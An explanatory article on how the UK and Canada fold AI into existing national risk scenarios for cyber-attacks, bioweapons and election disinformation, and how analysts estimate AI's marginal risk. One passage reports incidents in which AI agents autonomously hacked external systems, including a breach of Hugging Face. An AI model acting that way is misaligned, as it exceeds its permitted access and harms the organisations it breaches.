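# AI as an amplifier in government cyber, biological and disinformation risk scenarios

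## What does it mean to treat AI as an amplifier of an existing risk?

A national risk register is a government's list of serious events that could strike the country, such as floods, pandemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks. Each event has a score for how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Governments that keep such lists mostly assess how far artificial intelligence (AI) raises the likelihood or impact of events already on them, rather than listing AI as a separate event. This treats AI as an *amplifier*, which is something that changes the likelihood or impact of an existing scenario but has no scenario of its own.

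In July 2026 the UK government added a cyber-attack on water infrastructure to its risk register in response to reported attacks on the water sector, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). In the scenario, malware reaches a water company's control systems and recovery takes months, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes. The government puts the chance of this at between 5% and 25% and rates the impact as moderate. A panel of experts told US lawmakers in May 2026 that AI already makes such attacks easier to start, as Willson reported in *AI-fueled cyberattacks threaten water sector, experts say* (2026). If so, the official responsible for the UK entry does not need to add a separate one for AI, because the event is still a company losing control of its pumps and treatment works.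 Instead, the official reviews whether the existing likelihood and impact ratings are still right.

Edits of this sort are routine. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), for example, raised the likelihood score for disruption to global oil trade routes from 2 to 3 but kept the risk's title.

### What a register is for

The UK register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that departments use internally. The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes it as a planning tool, not a prediction. Planners want to know which emergencies they must be able to handle, but no list can include every possible one. The Cabinet Office's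 *About the National Risk Register* explains that the government therefore prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of critical services, and builds capabilities that work whatever the cause.

A large part of the reason it seems natural to treat AI as an amplifier is that the response to an emergency can be the same whatever caused it. A crew that brings water to a town by tanker does the same job whether a burst main or an AI-assisted hacker cut off the supply. AI matters to that crew only if it makes such outages more likely or makes them affect more people.

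Each entry is based on a *scenario*, a written description of one event. "Cyber-attack on a water company" could mean an afternoon's trouble with the billing system or months without safe water for a city, and a single number can't describe both. The UK therefore writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For the pandemic entry, this is an unknown pathogen that makes half the population ill, though according to the guide the real share could be higher or lower.

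The department responsible for an entry, its *risk owner*, scores the risk, and experts from inside and outside government challenge the result. According to an official account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials agree the scenario before departments receive a spreadsheet to fill in its likelihood and impact. The description of the event is therefore fixed before scoring begins, so if AI enters the discussion at the spreadsheet stage, it can change only the scores.

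The register covers only *acute* risks, which are discrete, time-bound events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire. *Chronic* risks are continuous, long-term challenges that do harm themselves and can also make acute risks more likely or worse. The standard example is climate change, which brings more floods and wildfires. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk. It removed chronic risks from the national assessment in 2022 and later analysed 26 of them separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). It says in the 2025 register that it did this because scoring by probability works less well for systemic, enduring risks.

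It makes sense to list chronic risks such as AI separately from acute ones, because it is unclear what a percentage chance of AI "occurring" in the next two years would mean. But the separation leaves AI with no score that an emergency planner can use. The 2026 guide links AI back to the acute list by requiring risk owners to show evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks, including AI, exacerbate acute events.

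### The UK scale

Two scores, each from 1 to 5, determine an entry's place on the UK matrix. The likelihood score measures the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario happens at least once within two years for malicious risks, such as cyber-attacks, or within five years for accidents and natural hazards. The guide uses a shorter window for malicious risks because they can change much more quickly. The impact score measures the harm the scenario would cause.

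The likelihood bands and impact labels below come from the 2026 guide. The figures for deaths, casualties and cost are example indicators from the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023), and are repeated in the 2025 edition. The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
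| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

Likelihood and impact scores vary separately. The water-company attack and the pandemic both have a likelihood of 4, but their impact scores are 3 and 5 respectively. The top likelihood band starts at 25%, which fits the government's view that everything on the register is fairly unlikely. Both scales are logarithmic, and one step up in likelihood means roughly five times the chance.

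Departments can estimate the likelihood of floods and accidents from data and models. Attackers choose their moment and their target, so for malicious risks assessors weigh the intent and capability of hostile actors and the vulnerability of likely targets. They turn the result into a percentage with the yardstick that UK intelligence analysts use to match words to probabilities. Its lowest band, "remote chance", covers everything from 0 to 5%, so scores of 1 and 3 both fall within it. Assessors also give each score a confidence rating, and the 2023 and 2025 registers show the uncertainty as lines around each plotted point.

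Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Under the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences across these dimensions drive the impact score. The 2023 and 2025 registers instead describe assessors scoring each dimension from 0 to 5 and then combining the scores. Neither description includes a formula. If the worst dimension determines the impact score, as the current wording suggests, AI can add harm in any other dimension without changing it.

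### Baseline, uplift and marginal risk

To claim that AI amplifies a risk is to make a comparison with a *baseline*, the likelihood and impact a scenario would have without the AI capability in question. Once attackers have the capability, nobody can observe the baseline. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) describes reports of cyber-attacks on water systems in at least seven US states in a single month. To attribute any of these attacks to AI, an analyst would have to know which attackers would have failed, or never tried, without it.

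Published baseline ratings can also be unreliable. The UK rated the impact of water infrastructure failure, which covers accidental loss of drinking water, at 1 in its 2023 and 2025 risk matrices and at 5 in 2026. The government attributes the change to further analysis, which pointed to much greater effects on essential services than it had expected, and its explanation does not mention AI. Since reanalysis alone can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other, a one-step rise after a review of AI is weak evidence that AI increased the risk.

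*Uplift* is how much AI improves a person's or group's performance at a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. The comparison matters because people without a chatbot can usually still turn to a search engine, a textbook, a ready-made hacking kit or a knowledgeable friend. *Marginal risk* is the risk AI adds to what already exists, after accounting for existing defences.

A large uplift can add little marginal risk. Suppose a model halves the time an attacker needs to break into a water company's office network. If the company keeps that network wholly separate from the systems that run its pumps, the uplift adds next to nothing to the chance of the scenario in the register. A modest improvement at the one step where most attackers get stuck, however, could add a great deal.

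### Three ways AI can change an entry

For a malicious scenario to happen, someone has to attempt it, the attempt has to succeed, and harm has to follow. AI can affect each of these steps.

AI can amplify an existing risk by increasing the number of people able to attempt an attack. The 2026 guide describes this for cyber-attacks, where automation lowers the barrier to entry. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Corman (2026) argued that few actors used to be both positioned and motivated to attack water systems, and that AI's ability to discover vulnerabilities is one of the things changing that. He also warned that a single outlier can do profound damage. If he is right, the number of potential attackers matters more than their average skill. In the UK method, a larger number means greater capability, and possibly greater intent, since easier attacks may tempt more people.

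AI can also raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, including for attackers who would have tried anyway. A state's hacking unit gains little from a lower barrier to entry, but it benefits from finding an unpatched controller sooner. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", as ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes him. His forecast involves both more attempts and a higher chance of success, as most real cases probably do.

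AI can also increase the harm each successful attack does. Malware that adapts while engineers try to remove it might extend recovery from months to a year. The amplifier idea fits this case a little awkwardly, because the reasonable worst-case scenario already fixes how bad the event is. If assessors had ruled out a more extreme version as too unlikely, such as an attack on ten water companies at once, and AI makes it plausible, they have to rewrite the scenario under the entry's existing title before they can rescore it.

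Some simple arithmetic shows how attempts and odds combine. Let *n* be the number of serious attempts in two years and *p* the chance that any one of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With invented figures of 20 attempts and a 0.5% chance of success each, the chance of at least one success is 9.5%. Doubling either the number of attempts or the chance of success per attempt raises it to 18%. Doubling both raises it to 33%, and only this change would move the entry from a likelihood of 4 to a 5. An official therefore cannot tell from the likelihood figure alone whether AI has brought in new attackers or made existing ones more capable, even though the remedies differ. Restricting access to a model might reduce the number of attempts (*n*), while better patching reduces the chance that each succeeds (*p*). The formula leaves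 out harm per success, which is part of the impact score.

The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful for cyber-attacks. Many companies run the same equipment, so a flaw that AI finds in one company's systems may expose all of them. If attempts are linked, then for given values of *n* and *p*, at least one success is less likely than the formula suggests, but several successes together are more likely. This shifts some of AI's effect from likelihood to impact.

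### The alternative: an entry of its own

A government could instead give AI its own entry, with a scenario, a risk owner and two scores. This would suit an event that cannot be described without AI. A common candidate is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. A member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. In an answer on 25 February 2026, the minister pointed to the treatment of AI as a chronic risk and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). When the new edition appeared in July, the Cabinet Office linked the added risks to the rapid advance of AI, but none of those it named was an AI event.

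A new technique does not by itself require a new entry in the register. *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre's annual report judged AI more likely to enhance and scale existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. The same story describes an AI-assisted discovery, a week earlier, of two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70% of the world's websites. That discovery fits poorly with the agency's judgement, but it changes little for the register, since an attack on a water company through a previously unknown flaw is still a cyber-attack on a water company.

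The amplifier approach is attractive in practice because it leaves each judgement with people who know the subject. Water officials, for example, assess how AI affects risks to water supplies. The approach also avoids counting one attack under two headings. But it works only if those officials can determine from evidence how far AI moves a given scenario from its baseline, and the answer may differ a good deal between hacking, biology and disinformation. Assessors who start from a list of known events will find AI's effects on those events, but somebody else has to look for risks that aren't on the list.

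## How do governments write AI into scenarios they already have?

The UK publishes enough of its risk assessment for outsiders to see how its treatment of AI has changed from one edition to the next. AI first appeared in its risk register in 2023, in two short background passages. In 2025 the government gave AI a chapter in a separate document on chronic risks, and its 2026 guide requires the departments responsible for emergency risks to consider AI at every update. The register's entries have kept the names of ordinary emergencies throughout.

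### AI enters the register in 2023

The 2023 register was the first to mention AI, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). In the same edition, the government stopped giving chronic, or long-term, risks their own entries and scores. For instance, officials removed serious and organised crime, which had been in the 2020 register, because they now classed it as chronic.

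The UK Government took the scores in that edition from a classified assessment that it had finalised in autumn 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November of that year. Assessors therefore formed any views they had on AI and cyber-attacks largely before generative AI was in wide use.

The two passages on AI come at the end of the methodology chapter. In one, the government wrote that advances in AI have implications for both chronic and acute risks. Its two examples were more harmful misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled the technology badly. The other is a box mostly about policy, including a planned summit on AI safety and a promised central function to monitor AI risks.

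Neither example had a score that AI could change, because the 2023 register had no entry for disinformation or competitiveness. The cyber entries would have been better candidates, but the passages on AI do not mention cyber-attacks. Tech Monitor describes one cyber entry, an attack on gas infrastructure that disrupts energy supplies for up to three months and causes deaths because people cannot heat their homes.

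Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained on Twitter that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it, Tech Monitor reported. CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* (2023) also found no detailed assessment of how AI could threaten the country. Jones spoke for the government as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister when the 2026 register came out.

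The 2025 edition did little to answer these complaints. It lists 11 changes to the UK Government's risk summaries since 2023, and none of the descriptions mentions AI. Two of the changes concern cyber-attacks, one on health and social care and one on transport, and the only explanation for either is that the scenario is a new version. Readers of the public version can't tell whether officials rewrote these two scenarios partly because of AI or for unrelated reasons.

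The 2025 edition lets officials update any risk as often as new evidence or events require. If a new AI model makes some kind of attack much easier, the department concerned no longer has to wait for the next full assessment to update the risk.

### The 2025 chapter on AI

The *Chronic risks analysis*, which the UK Government published on 8 July 2025, gives a much fuller account of AI. The Cabinet Office worked on it with the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. They used methods from futures research instead of scoring risks by probability. They reviewed the literature on each risk and had experts challenge it, then used workshops and existing government scenarios to describe how the risk might develop. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

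The UK Government focuses its AI chapter on *frontier AI*, highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It describes many harms that don't involve attackers, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and rising energy use. It expects that in the short term, easier access to AI will help less sophisticated malicious actors, particularly through open-source models, which people can download and run themselves. In the longer term, it sees a possible AI arms race between countries, which would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

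The chapter ends with a diagram of AI's connections to seven other risks. The table below gives all seven and shows which are acute.

| Connected risk | Type | How AI affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | acute | people could use AI to orchestrate more sophisticated attacks |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack | acute | people may use frontier AI to design bioweapons |
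| Disinformation and misinformation | chronic | AI can produce more convincing falsehoods, and falsehoods about AI also circulate |
| Fraud and illicit finance | chronic | AI could make false information more convincing and automate fraud on a larger scale |
| Serious and organised crime | chronic | gangs could become more effective and harder to detect, and new ones could start more easily |
| Dominance of global technology companies | chronic | the companies that own frontier tools gain capability and power |
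| Disproportionate impact on vulnerable people | chronic | biased data cause harm, and job losses could increase inequality |

Nearly every connection is worded with "could", "may" or "can". That is reasonable for a document about the long term, but it gives a risk owner a list of mechanisms without indicating how strong any of them is. The connection labelled CBRN covers only the design of biological weapons, and nothing in the diagram covers chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks.

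Only two of the seven connections lead directly to acute risks, and the public may find it hard to see a change in the scores of those risks. In the 2023 register, the UK Government sorted CBRN attacks into smaller, medium and larger-scale groups to protect sensitive information, and plotted each group at the average of its scenarios. If an official raised the likelihood of one biological scenario because of AI, the public would see only the group's average, which might not move enough to change the group's score.

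The other five connections lead to further chronic risks, which can in turn affect acute ones. In the chapter on cyber threats, for example, the UK Government links the growing sophistication of those threats to both organised crime and an attack on a UK retail bank. AI could therefore make the bank attack more likely by improving the attack itself and by strengthening the gangs that carry it out. An assessor who followed both routes might count the same improvement twice, but might miss the effect of stronger gangs by considering only the direct route. The analysis contains no scores, so it gives no way to add up the effects.

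The analysis also includes a workshop exercise that shows how to build a scenario from these connections. The government's example combines changing cyber threats, AI and a shortage of skills. Ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data until they pay) becomes more common and more severe because attackers use AI to design it. Firms try to hire more people to defend themselves, but too few workers have the skills, so many firms remain vulnerable. Participants then work out what might follow over the next 20 years or more and what they could do about it.

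AI causes only part of the harm in this example. The same ransomware would do much less damage in a country with plenty of trained defenders, so an assessor estimating how much harm AI adds would also need to know how many trained defenders the country has.

A scenario from the exercise would also need a further check before going onto the register. The government advises participants to keep the most challenging scenario they come up with, and recommends starting with a session in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable. But assessors for the register have to exclude highly unlikely versions of an event, so somebody would still have to decide whether the AI-designed ransomware, the hiring problem and the resulting outages are likely enough together to count as a reasonable worst case.

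AI can therefore affect a published score only if the owner of an acute entry decides that AI makes that event more likely or more harmful. If AI makes recruitment less fair or puts many clerical workers out of a job, the harm could be very large, but it would appear on the matrix only if it led to an emergency that already has an entry, such as public disorder.

### What risk owners have to show

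The UK Government's 2026 guide requires risk owners to show how chronic risks make acute events worse, so an owner who leaves AI out of an assessment should have to explain why. The requirement is supposed to connect this analysis to the register.

The rule does not specify what counts as evidence or how much is needed to change a score. For the attack on a water company, an owner might cite real attempts in which hackers used AI, although these do not show that the hackers needed it. The owner might instead cite tests in which a model found flaws in the equipment that controls pumps, but these do not show whether anyone will use a model that way.

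The guide gives much better evidence for flooding than for AI and cyber-attacks. It cites an Environment Agency estimate that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, which could rise to 8 million by 2050 because of climate change. An owner can use this estimate because it gives a starting point, an increase, a cause and a date. For AI and cyber-attacks, the guide describes faster and easier attacks but gives no figures. Part of the reason is that attackers, unlike floodwater, adapt to defences, so a comparable figure for AI would be harder to produce and would go out of date sooner.

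The amount of work is another difficulty. The government has identified 26 chronic risks, and the 2026 register has 95 entries, including linked scenarios, which makes 2,470 possible pairs. Most need little thought. AI, for example, has no obvious bearing on a volcanic eruption. But an owner who has to consider 26 chronic risks for each entry will probably rely heavily on connections others have already drawn, and for AI the published ones are the seven in the table above.

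Those connections may also become outdated. The UK Government describes the *Chronic risks analysis* as a snapshot and plans to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament. Its claim that the computing power used to train AI doubles every three to four months comes from a review published in 2023. Officials can update the acute entries whenever they have new evidence, but the main public document on how AI might affect those risks can't be updated in the same way.

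The diagram covers people who use AI to attack others, but recent events fall outside it. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports a series of incidents in which AI agents autonomously hacked into external systems, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models. An owner who considered only what human attackers might do with AI would leave such incidents out.

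Better incident data would help owners meet their duty. The government has promised to look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to ITPro. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the proposal is only under consideration and might cover only the operators of essential services that suffer an incident, not AI companies. The owner of the water entry might then learn of an attack but not of a similar failed attempt that an AI company had seen a month earlier.

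Owners also need to know what AI does for defenders. ITPro reports that two government pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems. Under the 2026 rule, assessors consider how chronic risks make acute events worse, but an assessor who considered only that would overstate how much AI adds to the risk. The score is supposed to reflect both the target's vulnerability and the attacker's capability, so it should fall if AI helps defenders more than attackers. The number of repaired flaws does not show whether it does, because we don't know how many of them an attacker would have found and used.

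### The new entries of 2026

When the 2026 register came out, the Cabinet Office announced seven new risks. Three are cyber-attacks, on water companies, police systems and data infrastructure. The Cabinet Office said these additions came "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation" of AI. This is the clearest public link the government has made between AI and particular entries, though "amid" means only that the additions coincided with AI's growth, not that AI was the reason for them.

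The UK Government explains the other new entries mainly by factors other than AI. In the 2026 guide, it attributes the water entry to reported attacks on the water sector. It discusses the data infrastructure entries under the heading "technology and AI", but mainly argues that the country has come to depend on vulnerable technologies. The table below lists the new entries named in the guide or the announcement, with the government's explanation for each. It has eight rows because the guide names seven new risks without the police entry, which the Cabinet Office includes in its own total of seven.

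| New entry | What the name identifies | Government's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack on water infrastructure | target | reported attacks on the water sector; AI in the background |
| Cyber-attack on data infrastructure | target | reliance on vulnerable technology; AI in the background |
| Cyber-attack on police systems | target | AI in the background |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | effect | reliance on vulnerable technology |
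| Digital resilience failure | effect | lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024 |
| Interference in the democratic process | target | a new and emerging area of risk |
| Disruption to the criminal justice system | effect | new operational and system-wide pressures |
| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | target | new operational and system-wide pressures |

None of the names refers to AI, and neither do the descriptions of the cyber and democracy entries that Infosecurity Magazine summarises. In the data infrastructure scenario, attackers break into one or more data centres where companies rent space for their equipment, and steal customer information and intellectual property. Recovery takes days or weeks, and restoring the information could take years. The attack on police systems compromises investigations and cuts officers off from intelligence, and the disruption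 could last for months. The government gives both scenarios the same ratings as the water attack.

The UK Government sometimes separates entries by the method of attack. The 2023 register has one entry for a conventional attack on gas infrastructure and another for a cyber-attack on it. The government explains in the register that it adds further scenarios when the impacts or the planning would be substantially different. A bombing and a malware attack meet that test because they need different responders, firefighters for the first and software engineers for the second. An attack in which hackers use AI to steal data would not need a separate entry if the data centre's staff would respond to it as they would to a data theft without AI.

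Ministers and officials describe AI's role in cyber-attacks differently. Jones said at the launch that AI "offers new ways for criminals to carry out cyber-attacks against us". Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026) reports that Richard Horne of the National Cyber Security Centre sees AI instead as a way to exploit old weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. The new entries fit Horne's account better, because they describe familiar kinds of attack on targets that had no cyber entry of their own in 2023. An assessor who agreed with Horne would raise the likelihood of existing scenarios before inventing new ones.

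The register now has an acute entry on interference in the democratic process. It had none at the time of the 2025 analysis, which connected AI to disinformation but classed disinformation as a chronic risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new entry covers attacks on election infrastructure, harassment of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material and "deterioration of the online information space", along with any foreign involvement in these. AI-generated falsehoods would fit most naturally under deterioration of the online information space, though hackers could also use AI to obtain material to leak.

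With the new entry, AI-generated disinformation can be scored for the first time. Scoring it is awkward because an information space usually deteriorates over years, and the register is meant for events with a beginning and an end. The entry's owner will have to decide how much of a gradual decline to count as part of a single emergency, such as a disputed election result, before assessing how much AI contributed to it.

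### A Canadian assessment of election threats

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also treats AI as a way to carry out a threat it already assesses. Its 2025 update on election threats, *Cyber threats to Canada's democratic process*, counts 60 reported AI-generated disinformation campaigns in 2023 and 2024, a period with 151 elections worldwide. The agency judges it almost certain that Russia, China and a range of non-state actors use generative AI to spread disinformation and create division in democratic societies. It also thinks it very likely that Russia and China will remain responsible for most of the AI-enabled activity against democratic processes that analysts can trace to a state.

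The agency's assessment gives more detail about who uses AI, and for what, than the published summaries of the UK's new entry. But its probability terms describe how hostile actors are likely to behave, whereas a UK likelihood score is the chance that one defined event will happen within two years. Russia could be almost certain to use AI against elections even if the chance of serious disruption to any particular vote were small.

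The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security could not attribute most of the AI-enabled campaigns it studied to specific actors. That would also be a problem for a UK risk owner, because the UK method estimates the likelihood of an attack partly from the intent and capability of potential attackers. Analysts who do not know who ran a campaign can record that it used AI, but they have little basis for judging whether the same people could do more damage next time.

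## How is the added risk from AI estimated?

To say how much AI adds to a scenario, an assessor has to estimate the same risk twice, once with AI and once without it. That is hard to do for a whole scenario at once. It is easier to split the scenario into parts and estimate each one, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In simplified form, their calculation is

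expected harm per year = capable actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

AI's effect is the result with AI divided by the result without it.

Expected harm is a long-run average, so a scenario can have an expected harm of £36 million a year and still cause no harm in most years. The UK likelihood score is instead the chance of at least one success within two years. To get that score from this method, an official would have to apply the formula given earlier to the number of attempts and the chance of success.

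### A worked example

Estimating the chance of success usually takes the most work, because an attack has several steps and all of them have to succeed. Suppose attackers of a water company must get into its office network, move from there to the network that runs the pumps, take over the control equipment, and keep the engineers out long enough to do harm. The figures in this example are invented. Without AI, the steps succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, so the whole attack succeeds 3.6% of the time. Five groups each try twice a year, and each success costs £100 million.

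| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Ratio to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 3.6% | £36 million | 1 |
| AI raises the first step from 0.9 to 1.0 | 10 | 4.0% | £40 million | 1.1 |
| AI raises the third step from 0.1 to 0.3 | 10 | 10.8% | £108 million | 3 |
| AI raises the third step to 0.3 and doubles attempts | 20 | 10.8% | £216 million | 6 |

The attackers in this example already get into the office network nine times in ten, so an AI system that never failed at that step would add only a ninth to the total harm, however alarming it looked in a demonstration. They succeed at the control equipment only one time in ten, so a system that raised this to three in ten would triple the harm.

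A ratio can also mislead if the baseline risk isn't stated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Tripling the risk in the example adds £72 million a year in expected harm, while tripling a risk with an expected harm of £1 million a year adds £2 million.

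An assessor who doesn't know how widely attackers will use AI can repeat the calculation under different assumptions. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes three versions: one without AI, one in which AI changes only some steps, and one in which it changes every step it feasibly could. Changing one step at a time also shows where a defence would help most.

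Multiplying the success rates for each step can give a wrong estimate when attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 10% of the time. Multiplying the average rate of 50% for each step gives 25%, but 41% of attempts get through both, because the same skilled people tend to pass both steps. Building a separate model for each type of attacker reduces this error. Murray and colleagues sort attackers on a scale from hobbyists to the most capable states, and combine these with types of target and types of attack. That could give 560 combinations, so they model only a smaller set, chosen mainly for how well it fits past attacks and how much AI might matter.

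The choice of steps is also a judgement. Murray and colleagues accept that narrow steps are easier to estimate, but that a detailed chain leaves out routes an expert would have allowed for without thinking about it. If AI helped attackers trick an engineer into entering the commands, they could skip the difficult third step. A better estimate of that step wouldn't help, because the assessor would have the wrong chain.

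### Where the numbers come from

Assessors can draw on six main sources of evidence, and none of them covers the whole calculation.

| Method | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence judgement in words | what analysts believe hostile actors can do and intend to do | the size of AI's effect, unless somebody attaches a number |
| Human uplift trial | how much better people perform a task with AI than without it | how many people would try, and whether they resemble the participants |
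| Capability test on a single step | whether a model can complete a set task | attackers' intentions, the other steps and, often, real defences |
| Structured expert forecast | what specialists think a factor would be at a stated level of AI capability | anything the specialists don't know or all get wrong |
| Causal model | how the factors combine into a total | routes and scenarios the modellers didn't include |
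| Incident count | attacks that somebody detected and reported | undetected attacks, and what the attackers would have done without AI |

Intelligence analysts can use secret information about intentions, which tests of a model cannot reveal. But a verbal judgement, such as the National Cyber Security Centre's view that AI will mostly enhance existing techniques, gives the direction of the change but not its size. Murray and colleagues object that forecasts that use words such as "significantly" are hard to prove wrong. By contrast, a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage would clearly be wrong if annual losses hardly changed.

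Uplift trials come closest to measuring uplift as this reference defines it. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), trials on cyber and weapons risks typically compare AI with what people can find through an internet search. Persuasion experiments can similarly compare messages written by AI with messages written by people. If AI doubles the success rate at one step in a trial, an assessor can double the estimated success rate for that step in the chain, provided the participants are reasonably similar to the attackers.

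These trials are expensive, and their results apply to a particular model that developers may soon replace. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* summarises a 2026 international scientific review, which warned that researchers who run or publish such studies on biological weapons may inadvertently break national security laws or weapons treaties. The review added that relevant data are often classified, especially on how states use AI. The published evidence may therefore be most limited on states, which are among the most important actors.

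Capability tests are much cheaper, and researchers can repeat them on each new model. Murray and colleagues rely on them for this reason, but use only tests on which the best models still score well below the maximum, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. An assessor who follows this rule needs harder tests as models improve. A test score also can't be used directly in the risk calculation. An assessor who knows that a model can solve a certain hacking exercise still doesn't know how often a criminal gang with that model would break into a water company's network.

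Murray and colleagues use expert forecasts to relate a model's test score to the risk it adds. They rank the tasks in a test by difficulty and choose about five. For each task, they ask specialists to imagine a model that can solve it more than nine times out of ten but cannot reliably solve anything harder. The specialists then estimate one factor, such as the chance that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a given type of malware. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. After discussing their answers, the specialists revise them individually, and the researchers combine the revised figures. These link test scores to values of the factor, so the researchers can estimate a new model's effect from its score.

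Few people know both AI and a field such as water security well, so researchers have also tried using language models as forecasters, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. This saves time, but both sets of forecasts may rest on the same mistaken assumptions about a kind of attack that nobody has seen yet.

A causal model combines the estimates. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the range the experts gave and multiplies the values, which produces a spread of possible losses. Modellers can then estimate, for example, the chance of losses above a billion dollars in a year. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine cyber scenarios and finds that all four factors contribute to AI's effect.

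The "without AI" estimates need checking as much as the "with AI" ones. Murray and colleagues base theirs on historical rates, case studies and expert review. To test whether one reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, was checking the figures, they secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This suggests he checked carefully, but he was only one reviewer, and he could still have missed errors that came from mistaken beliefs he shared with the researchers.

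Incident counts are based on real attacks, but Murray and colleagues found too few reports about AI for robust statistics, and old incidents may be of little help in estimating the risk from new models. They note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years still puts an upper limit on the risk in that period, though not on the risk from future models.

The number of capable actors is probably the hardest of the four factors to estimate. Trials and capability tests show what people or models can do when asked, but not how many people want to attack a water company. Intelligence and incident reports give some idea of that, but rarely a figure.

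### Choosing what to compare with

The most widely cited guide to marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote it for AI models that anyone can download, but the same steps work for AI in general. An analyst should:

1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. establish how much risk already exists without the models in question;
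3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. look for evidence that the models add risk beyond this;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show by itself that the models add risk. For instance, a study might establish that a chatbot gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

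Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to the automated search for software flaws, and in February 2024 judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers already had automated tools, the researchers knew of no case of attackers succeeding with an open model, and defenders could use the same models. Their judgement rested on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The 2026 review that Security Management summarises found particularly strong evidence that AI helps attackers discover software vulnerabilities. This doesn't prove that attackers have gained more than defenders, but an assessor can no longer rely on the 2024 judgement. The stated assumptions show what to recheck.

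The estimate can also depend heavily on what "without AI" means. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists comparisons with human performance, the models available at an earlier date, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Suppose the water attack succeeds 3.6% of the time without AI, 9% with last year's models and 10.8% with this year's. The new models triple the risk compared with no AI, but raise it by only a fifth compared with last year's models.

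If assessors reset the baseline each year, they may never notice how much the risk has grown in total. Five successive 20% increases each look small, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.5. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. For open releases, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls comparison with existing models "a slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that absolute risk could rise undetected.

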